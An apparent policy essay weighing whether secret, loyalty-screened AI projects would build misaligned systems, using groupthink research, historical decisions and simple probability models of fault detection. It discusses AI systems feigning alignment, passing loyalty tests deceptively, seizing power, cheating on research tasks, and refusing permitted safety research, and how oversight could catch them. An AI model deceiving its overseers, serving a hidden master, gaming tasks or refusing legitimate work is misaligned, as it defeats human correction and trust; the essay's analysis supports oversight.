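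Secrecy around the Bay of Pigs invasion was more effective at excluding critics than at keeping information from Cuba. Four months before the landing, Cuban agents sent home a detailed report on the training base in Guatemala, including an estimate of how many bombers the exiles had. American newspapers also wrote about the camps.

Some officials doubted the plan to invade Cuba. Senator William Fulbright denounced it at a meeting with Kennedy, according to Time's *How the Cuban Invasion Failed*. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the president that he was in favour, although he privately lacked enthusiasm for it. Two other senior foreign policy advisers, Chester Bowles and Adlai Stevenson, shared Fulbright's view but weren't at the meeting. General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, later testified that he had had misgivings from the start, according to War on the Rocks. The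 apparent agreement therefore seems to have come more from silence than from shared belief.

A franker discussion might not have stopped the invasion. The military chiefs had reviewed the Trinidad plan and given it a "fair chance" of success, so outside reviewers could also be too optimistic. Documents and memoirs released since Janis wrote suggest that Kennedy worried mainly about the political damage each option could do, and that the group's wish to stay close mattered less than Janis thought.

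Participants also disagreed about why the landing failed. Colonel Jack Hawkins, who ran the military side, believed Kennedy had doomed it by cancelling an air strike. Kirkpatrick thought it had never come close to succeeding. Bissell's office wrote a rebuttal to Kirkpatrick's report, and the CIA's next director, John McCone, burned most of the report's 20 copies to keep it from the agency's critics.

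### How groupthink theory has held up

Janis built the theory by comparing disastrous decisions with successful ones. He already knew how each had ended, which may have affected what he noticed. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) tested the theory more systematically. They used historians' and other writers' accounts of ten decisions to score how closely each group resembled several standard types. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that Tetlock's team agreed with Janis about his seven original cases. But the team found that President Carter's advisers had not shown groupthink when they planned the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. That mission still failed, so avoiding groupthink doesn't guarantee a good result.

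Careful deliberation probably leads to better outcomes. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) studied 19 international crises and found that American interests suffered more when the president's group had made more mistakes in how it decided, such as searching poorly for information.

Studies have mostly failed to support Janis's central claim that closeness makes groups prone to these faults. Tetlock and colleagues found only a weak link between closeness and the pressure to agree. A review of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between closeness and the quality of decisions, and in several experiments the members of closer groups held back less. As Aldag points out in *Groupthink* (2022), Park (2000) tested 23 predictions of the theory and found support for two, while seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Aldag thinks the theory survives mainly because it makes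 a good story.

The evidence about leaders is stronger. Four laboratory studies supported the idea that domineering leaders make discussion worse, and a fifth had mixed results. In one of them, by Leana (1985), groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's own, even though their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did.

McCauley (1989) looked for the same difference in Janis's historical cases. He concluded that some who went along with the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam had private doubts, while in four other cases the members sincerely believed in the decision. The best predictors of groupthink were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promoted a particular solution, and members with similar backgrounds and views, but he studied only eight decisions. In the only laboratory test of isolation that Esser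 found, isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but they also consulted experts more often.

A covert project would have at least two of these features, because secrecy isolates its staff and loyalty screening makes them more alike. Its members would not need to be friends. Bertram Raven, who studied the cover-up of the Watergate burglary, found little mutual affection among President Nixon's advisers, but they were loyal to Nixon and wanted to belong to the group. Paul 't Hart saw something similar in the Iran–Contra affair, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and officials complied in advance with what they thought President Reagan wanted.

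### One dissenter and the facts nobody mentions

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s show that a single dissenter can make others much less likely to conform. A student had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several other people, all working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer aloud. Students on their own almost never made a mistake, but 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave its wrong answer about 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, students made only a quarter as many errors.

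Asch also tried taking the ally away. Students' errors rose sharply if the ally joined the majority halfway through, but less if the ally made an excuse and left the room. This suggests that a dissenter who gives in may do more harm than one who resigns. Comparing lines among strangers is very different from challenging an employer, but the students had almost nothing to lose by speaking up, while an engineer might have a lot.

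Without an ally, people who share the same doubts may each think they are the only one and so say nothing. Aldag traces this idea to the psychologist Richard Schanck, who called it pluralistic ignorance in the 1930s.

Groups can also miss facts when nobody is afraid. Suppose four people are deciding whether to release an AI model. They all know the same three reasons to release it, and each knows a different reason not to. Each person arrives at the meeting in favour of release, having seen three reasons for it and only one against. Together they know four reasons against, but they will discover this only if they share them.

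Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. The groups talked far more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

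The risk should be greater in a covert project, because compartmentalisation gives each person different facts by design. The Bay of Pigs planners had a similar problem. The military chiefs preferred another landing site, and Bissell's aides knew that the goal could not be achieved, but neither fact seems to have reached the people who made the decision.

The head of a loyal team could try to make up for missing critics by asking someone to argue against the plan. In one experiment that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups with a member who really disagreed came up with more and better solutions than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. In another, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may discount an objection if they know the speaker doesn't mean it, or they may feel that listening to it has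 already made them open-minded. A devil's advocate could still expose a simple error, but is a poor substitute for a safety researcher who thinks the system is dangerous and keeps saying so.

### The decision to invade Ukraine

Very few people seem to have known Russia's plan for the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that began on 24 February 2022. The Ukrainian general Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, the British analyst Jack Watling and two colleagues studied the first months of the war for the Royal United Services Institute in London. They reported in November 2022 that even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of the invasion only days before it began, and that combat units received their orders only hours before. Many of the officers best placed to find practical faults in the plan therefore had little or no chance to do so.

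Vladimir Putin consulted his Security Council in a meeting that Russian television showed on 21 February 2022. He asked its members in turn whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. Every speaker supported recognition. But Putin asked nobody on camera about a full-scale invasion, and officials may have spoken differently in private.

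Putin had competent critics. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, publicly warned against a war with Ukraine several weeks before it began. Egorov and Sonin cite research by David and Miron (2023) that found Putin ignored advice from military and foreign policy experts, in public and in private, unless it fully supported the war. Putin had also come to rely more on old personal connections and had given high posts to as many as seven former bodyguards.

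The Washington Post gave the clearest account of misreporting in August 2022. It reported that the FSB, Russia's main security service, had assured the Kremlin that Ukraine's government would quickly collapse, although polls done for the FSB suggested that many Ukrainians would resist. American officials had said in March that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the army was doing, but they meant reports he received after the war started.

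None of this is firm evidence. Much of it comes from Ukrainian and Western officials, whose governments were opposing Russia, and historians can't check it in Russian archives. Egorov and Sonin call the evidence for a breakdown in Russian intelligence and decision-making anecdotal. Even if the FSB's reports were as optimistic as The Washington Post described, the officers might have written them out of fear, in hope of rewards or because they believed them.

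People outside Putin's circle made mistakes too. Most analysts who assumed that leaders weigh costs and benefits thought Putin was bluffing, and many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. The Kremlin may therefore have erred partly because Ukraine's resistance was hard to predict. The strongest argument against how Putin decided is that he seems to have excluded or ignored the people who could have told him how uncertain the outcome was.

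### When small groups decide well

People in a small group who trust each other can be franker than people in a large one. They may admit a mistake to five old colleagues that they would not admit to fifty. The finding that closer groups sometimes hold back less supports this. A small group can also meet within the hour, which matters if an AI system has started to behave strangely.

Kennedy's own record is the best example. In October 1962, eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs, he and a small group of advisers met in secret to decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. McCauley thinks they settled too quickly on a military response, but they compared the options carefully and chose a naval blockade over an attack. This time Kennedy brought in what Kirkpatrick calls the best brains in Washington to judge the plan. The Bay of Pigs group had also been small and secretive, so the difference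 lay in whom Kennedy invited and what he asked them to do.

Methodical procedure can protect even an isolated group from groupthink. Neck and Moorhead (1992) studied the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. The jury had most of the features that Janis thought led to groupthink, but the researchers found no signs of it and attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical way of working. The Manhattan Project physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere also worked in secret, and they correctly concluded that it could not.

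Large, open bodies also make disastrous decisions. The United States had a free press and an elected Congress when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Egorov and Sonin note that the decision to invade was based partly on a dramatic underestimate of what the civil war and reconstruction would cost.

The evidence suggests that a group decides worse when its leader makes the preferred answer clear and nobody independent examines that answer. It doesn't show that small, loyal groups always decide worse, so the fourth link is too strong if it means that. The head of a covert project could avoid revealing a preference by asking for other people's opinions first. Arranging an independent review is much harder, because the reviewer might expose the project.

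### Signs an outsider could see

A board member or legislator rarely sits in on such discussions, but some of their faults leave traces. Each has possible innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Known critics were not invited | They lacked relevant knowledge, or the matter was urgent |
| Advice is always unanimous | The questions were easy, or members settled their differences earlier |
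| No record exists of rejected options | Lawyers advised against keeping detailed notes |
| The people who proposed a plan also assessed it | Nobody else had the expertise |
| Senior staff heard the plan only in spoken briefings | The organisation feared theft or leaks |
| People who brought bad news soon lost influence | Their work was poor for other reasons |

One unanimous decision reveals little about how a group decides, but a long run of them reveals more. If five advisers independently judge a hard yes-or-no question, and each has an 80% chance of being right, they will all agree only about a third of the time. An outsider who saw them agree on ten such questions in a row could reasonably conclude that they weren't judging independently or weren't saying what they thought.

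A board member could also ask management to name the last important plan it dropped because of an internal objection, and speak privately to the person who objected. A healthy organisation should find this easy. Minutes are less reliable, because a group that knows outsiders will read them can record rejected options that nobody seriously considered.

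## From a screened team to a misaligned AI system

The last claim in the argument about covert projects is that a small, loyal staff that makes bad decisions is more likely to build an AI system that doesn't obey it. Nobody has a record of covert frontier projects to check this against, so the claim rests on reasoning about how people find and fix faults in AI systems.

### Who has made the argument

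In an essay on secret AGI published by AI Futures Project in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier ability three to nine months after achieving it. He predicted that leaders would keep AGI secret for longer while they used it to automate their own research. A few dozen alignment staff and a similarly small group of decision-makers would have to judge whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo compared this to physicists checking whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. He expected arguments with equally high stakes, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

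He is pessimistic because AI developers lack the kind of theory that other engineers rely on. He wrote that SpaceX simulates its Starship launches with well-understood physics and decades of measurements, and the rocket still kept blowing up. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what aims a system will acquire in training, and they can't reliably measure those aims afterwards.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its leaders believe is aligned, but his rough odds don't clearly support this. He gives 15% to a system with the wrong aims, 15% to one whose aims break down in new situations and 5% to one whose concepts differ subtly from its makers', for a total of 35% for misalignment in the narrow sense. Another 10% covers systems that turn out as their makers intended but have terrible side effects or reflect their makers' vices. Another 50% goes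 to two categories he doesn't define, and the odds add up to only 95%.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from bad intentions rather than secrecy. They worry mainly that the AI would do what the plotters wanted, but they also consider plotters who have failed to align their AI without realising it. Such a coup might well succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. They think people are less likely to attempt a coup with an AI that is obviously misaligned, so the dangerous faults are the ones the plotters haven't noticed.

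Neither work makes the full five-link argument. Kokotajlo's essay contributes the small team and its poor decisions, and *AI-enabled coups* contributes the illegitimate aim. The idea that screening for loyalty makes the team less competent comes from the research on dictators.

### The case for openness

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Companies would publish test results for their internal models once the models reached agreed scores. They would let at least 10,000 outside researchers study every model in internal use, under heavy monitoring. They would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they think the system doesn't endanger the public, and let their staff criticise it online without prior approval.

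He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for misalignment. The same few people would still make the decisions, but many more people could criticise them.

Kokotajlo once opposed this kind of openness because he thought it would speed up the race between developers. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn the secrets even if the American public doesn't. He isn't confident in his analysis and is even less confident in his proposals.

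Readers of AI Futures Project's essay objected that American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so published results could show competitors which research was worth copying. One participant put the chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse at between 2% and 20%. Another replied that the effect on the whole industry matters more than the cost to one company, and that the main question is whether companies would spend more on safety if their competitors were further behind. Participants also discussed misuse by outside researchers, which close monitoring could probably limit.

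A more basic objection was that openness would not spread power, because whoever chooses the system's aims would still hold all of it. That may be right, but an outsider with no power over those aims could still find a fault in the system.

*Model access for third-parties*, published in July 2026, warns of a growing gap between the models that company staff can use and those available to outside safety researchers. It calls closing the gap a top priority for the next 6 to 12 months.

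The head of an illegitimate project would not keep such promises voluntarily. But if the law required public reporting, the head would have to break that law before doing anything else wrong, and overseers could act on the violation without proving the project's purpose.

### Fewer people looking for faults

Suppose an AI system has one dangerous fault, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all n reviewers miss it is 0.95^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^n. A group of 100 reviewers would find the fault 99.4% of the time, a group of 20 would find it 64% of the time, and a group of five 23%.

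Secrecy and loyalty screening can each cause part of this damage. If secrecy cut the number of reviewers from 100 to 20, the chance of finding the fault would fall by about 35 percentage points. If screening then cut the number to five, the chance would fall by about another 40 points. A lawful secret project therefore already has much of this problem.

The calculation overestimates every team's chance of spotting a dangerous fault because it treats reviewers as independent, when people who trained together and use the same tests tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all dangerous faults are of a kind nobody on the team would recognise, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting any other fault. Each reviewer's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance for a team of n reviewers is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^n).

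| Reviewers | Chance of finding the fault if they work independently | Chance if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |

A team with this blind spot can never do better than 50%, however large it grows. Adding 80 like-minded reviewers to a team of 20 raises its chance from 44% to 50%. Adding five outsiders instead raises it to 55%, even if their blind spots are as large as the team's, as long as they are unrelated to the team's. Kokotajlo's 10,000 outside researchers would therefore help partly because they think differently from the company's staff, not only because there are many of them.

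Shared blind spots also weaken the case against covert projects. If the safety researchers at an open company all learned the same methods, 100 of them might do little better than a covert team of 20. The covert team would do much worse only if it was tiny or if screening had made its members even more alike. For example, if 80% of dangerous faults fell in the shared blind spot and each reviewer still had a 5% chance overall of finding a dangerous fault, a team of 20 would find it 20% of the time.

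### Less skill at alignment

A project can also keep enough reviewers but lose the best ones. If each of the 20 independent reviewers had a 2% chance of spotting the fault instead of 5%, the team would find it 33% of the time instead of 64%. It would need 51 such reviewers to get back to 64%. Skill also matters after the discovery, because someone has to work out what caused the fault and remove that cause, not just the symptom the reviewers noticed.

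Screening for loyalty doesn't necessarily remove skill at alignment. A researcher can be brilliant at finding hidden aims in a model and not care who controls it. If this skill and willingness to object are unrelated, screening shrinks the pool without lowering its average skill. Evidence from public protests suggests that safety staff object more often than their colleagues, but it doesn't show that the most skilled among them object most.

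The head could also retrain loyal engineers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had worked in the field for only two and a half years on average. A good engineer might catch up in about that time, but would need somebody to learn from, and a project in a hurry may not have that long.

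A project can also inherit safety work. Researchers publish many of their methods, and Chen and colleagues have released their code and tests. A team that starts from an open company's model also benefits from the checks its colleagues have already made. This is a strong objection to the claim that a covert project would have to solve alignment from scratch.

However, inherited work doesn't cover what the team changes. Suppose the original model had one dangerous fault and the team's alterations add another. The company's 100 independent reviewers look for the first and the team's five look for the second. The chance that they find both is 99.4% × 23%, or about 22%, which is hardly better than if the five had built the whole model. The alterations may also be more dangerous than ordinary product changes, because a model trained to obey the law would have to become willing to break it. One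 reader of the AI Futures Project essay asked whether anyone could train an AI to serve a small group without making it misaligned more broadly, a question the essay and its replies don't settle.

### Warnings that go nowhere

A reviewer who finds a fault still has to report it. If half of the people who noticed the fault kept quiet, each reviewer's chance of noticing and reporting it would drop from 5% to 2.5%. A team of 100 would still hear about the fault 92% of the time, but a team of 20 would hear about it only 40% of the time, and a team of five only 12%. Silence does more damage in a small team because there may be nobody else who noticed the fault.

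Leaders can also dismiss a warning after hearing it. Kokotajlo expects them to want to believe that they haven't taken huge risks and that the methods they approved were sound. A system that has behaved well so far makes this easy to believe, but a misaligned system pretending to be aligned would also behave well.

Some safety questions would be especially awkward to raise in a covert project. Kokotajlo's examples include what an AI should do if its developers become corrupt, and whether it should then defy them and alert the public. In an open company this is a hard design question, but an engineer who raised it in a covert project would sound like they objected to the project.

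The most natural reply is that a ruler who depends on an AI badly wants it to obey. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI risk podcast AXRP, takes this further in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He argues that an AI hiding its loyalty to the head of a company would look much like one hiding its own aims from the head, so a sensible head would worry about having built the second kind. Even a head who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would be accepting a 5% chance of disaster, and the heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives to lose.

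Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company's own tests might give it good reason to think the AI was loyal, even if the AI could deceive. A company about to release the system would also have already accepted some risk, perhaps 5% or 0.5%. Davidson doubted that making the system secretly loyal would add much to this risk, but admitted not having thought this through. Training an AI to deceive might add some risk, though nobody would be training it to be disloyal to its makers.

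Filan then pointed out that a coup plan would also involve giving the AI more power than the company otherwise would. Davidson agreed. Someone planning a coup would probably want to spread their AI faster than competitors spread theirs, so a fear of misalignment could hold them back. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* likewise says that this fear may make some power-seekers less willing to use AI at all.

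Fear will not deter everyone equally, and the people who go ahead may be those who underestimate the risk. Suppose ten people could start a covert project, the true risk of losing control is 11%, and their estimates of it are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%. Their estimates are right on average. If each would accept a risk of no more than 5%, only the two with the lowest estimates go ahead. Their average estimate is 3%, less than a third of the true figure. The people who run covert projects may therefore be unusually likely to dismiss a warning, even if most people with the same opportunity would take it seriously.

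### Haste from fear of exposure

A covert project may not last long enough to finish testing its system. Suppose a newly trained system has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous fault, and each month of testing and repair halves that chance. Each month also brings a 4% chance that somebody exposes the project.

| Months of testing | Chance that a dangerous fault remains | Chance of exposure or of using a faulty system |
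|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 5% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 13.7% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 22% |

A project head who thought exposure was as bad as losing control of the AI would stop testing after two months, when the combined risk is lowest, and accept a 5% chance of a dangerous fault. If the monthly chance of exposure rose to 10%, the head would stop after one month and accept a 10% chance of a dangerous fault. Most other people would want testing to continue for as long as possible, because they would be glad if somebody exposed the project.

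This reasoning applies only if the project would gain from finishing sooner and its head believes that exposure is a serious threat. Overseers who make exposure more likely will stop more projects, but they will also give the heads of projects they haven't yet found more reason to rush. A clear way to stop the work and come forward, with a lighter penalty for doing so early, might reduce that pressure.

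Open companies have reasons to hurry too. If an open company had a 4% chance each month of losing its market to a competitor, and considered that as bad as losing control of its AI, it would also stop testing after two months. Fear of exposure makes a covert project more reckless than an open company only if the project also fears competitors, or fears exposure more than the open company fears competitors.

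A covert project might face less competition. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety. But getting to that position could intensify the race, because everyone else would have more to lose by coming second. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentrating power would raise or lower the other risks from AI on balance.

### AI systems in place of safety staff

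The head of a covert project might hope that AI systems could replace the missing safety researchers, and evidence from August 2026 partly supports this. Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents succeeded on all ten, and their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the 28 researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The study deliberately chose failures that existing tests can measure. Improving a model on only one test didn't carry over to others, so somebody still had to choose a good range of tests. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of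 1,601 recorded attempts because the agents had cheated. Judging which research is worth doing seems harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% by chance. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, a covert project would be unwise to rely on AI to decide which dangers to look for, although AI could help it fix the ones it already knew about.

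### When the loyal subordinates are machines

The able vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model is dangerous because he has interests of his own. AI workers don't need pensions or jobs under the next ruler. If developers could reliably train them to serve one person, that person could have a staff that was both loyal and extremely able. The tradeoff would then disappear for every job that AI could do.

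*AI-enabled coups* treats AI systems loyal to a single leader as one of its central dangers. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. A workforce of AI systems loyal only to the president would have carried out those orders.

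Such loyalty isn't the default. *AI-enabled coups* predicts pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms as well as their leaders' instructions, especially in government and the armed forces. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but two Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced often refused to take part in that research. An AI that only appeared to cooperate would be much more dangerous than one that refused, because the head of a project can see a refusal.

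A ruler who replaces people with copies of one AI system therefore depends on that system's loyalty being real. Suppose a ruler has 100 human subordinates, each with an independent 5% chance of being disloyal. About five will probably be disloyal, and the other 95 can help catch or outvote them. Now suppose the ruler instead has 100 copies of one AI system, with a 5% chance that the system is misaligned. The expected number of disloyal subordinates is still five, but the actual number will be either zero or 100, and if it is 100, the ruler has no loyal subordinates left to stop them.

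Using several unrelated systems would reduce this risk. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, mainly so that no single person or company can capture them all. The same policy would limit the damage from one misaligned model. A covert project that had built only one frontier system could not protect itself this way, and copies of that system would be bad at checking one another.

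Testing the AI's loyalty would help only if a disloyal AI was likely to fail. Suppose the head begins with a 5% suspicion that the AI has hidden aims, and a loyal AI always passes the test. A pass reduces the suspicion to about 0.5% if a disloyal AI would fail 90% of the time, but only to about 4.5% if a disloyal AI is capable enough to pass 90% of the time. As AI systems become more capable, the head will need better tests, and people or tools able to design them.

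A truly loyal AI would protect the head of a covert project from betrayal, but it could still endanger everyone else. Forethought points out that a perfectly aligned AI would still be catastrophic in the hands of someone staging a coup. A comment on *The Alignment Trap* makes the related point that progress on alignment also increases what dictators can do. Published safety research could therefore make a covert project less likely to lose control of its AI and more likely to succeed in seizing power. Rules that let independent auditors inspect a model for secret loyalties are a better use of that research, because the same inspection can reveal both an AI that secretly serves someone and one that serves nobody.
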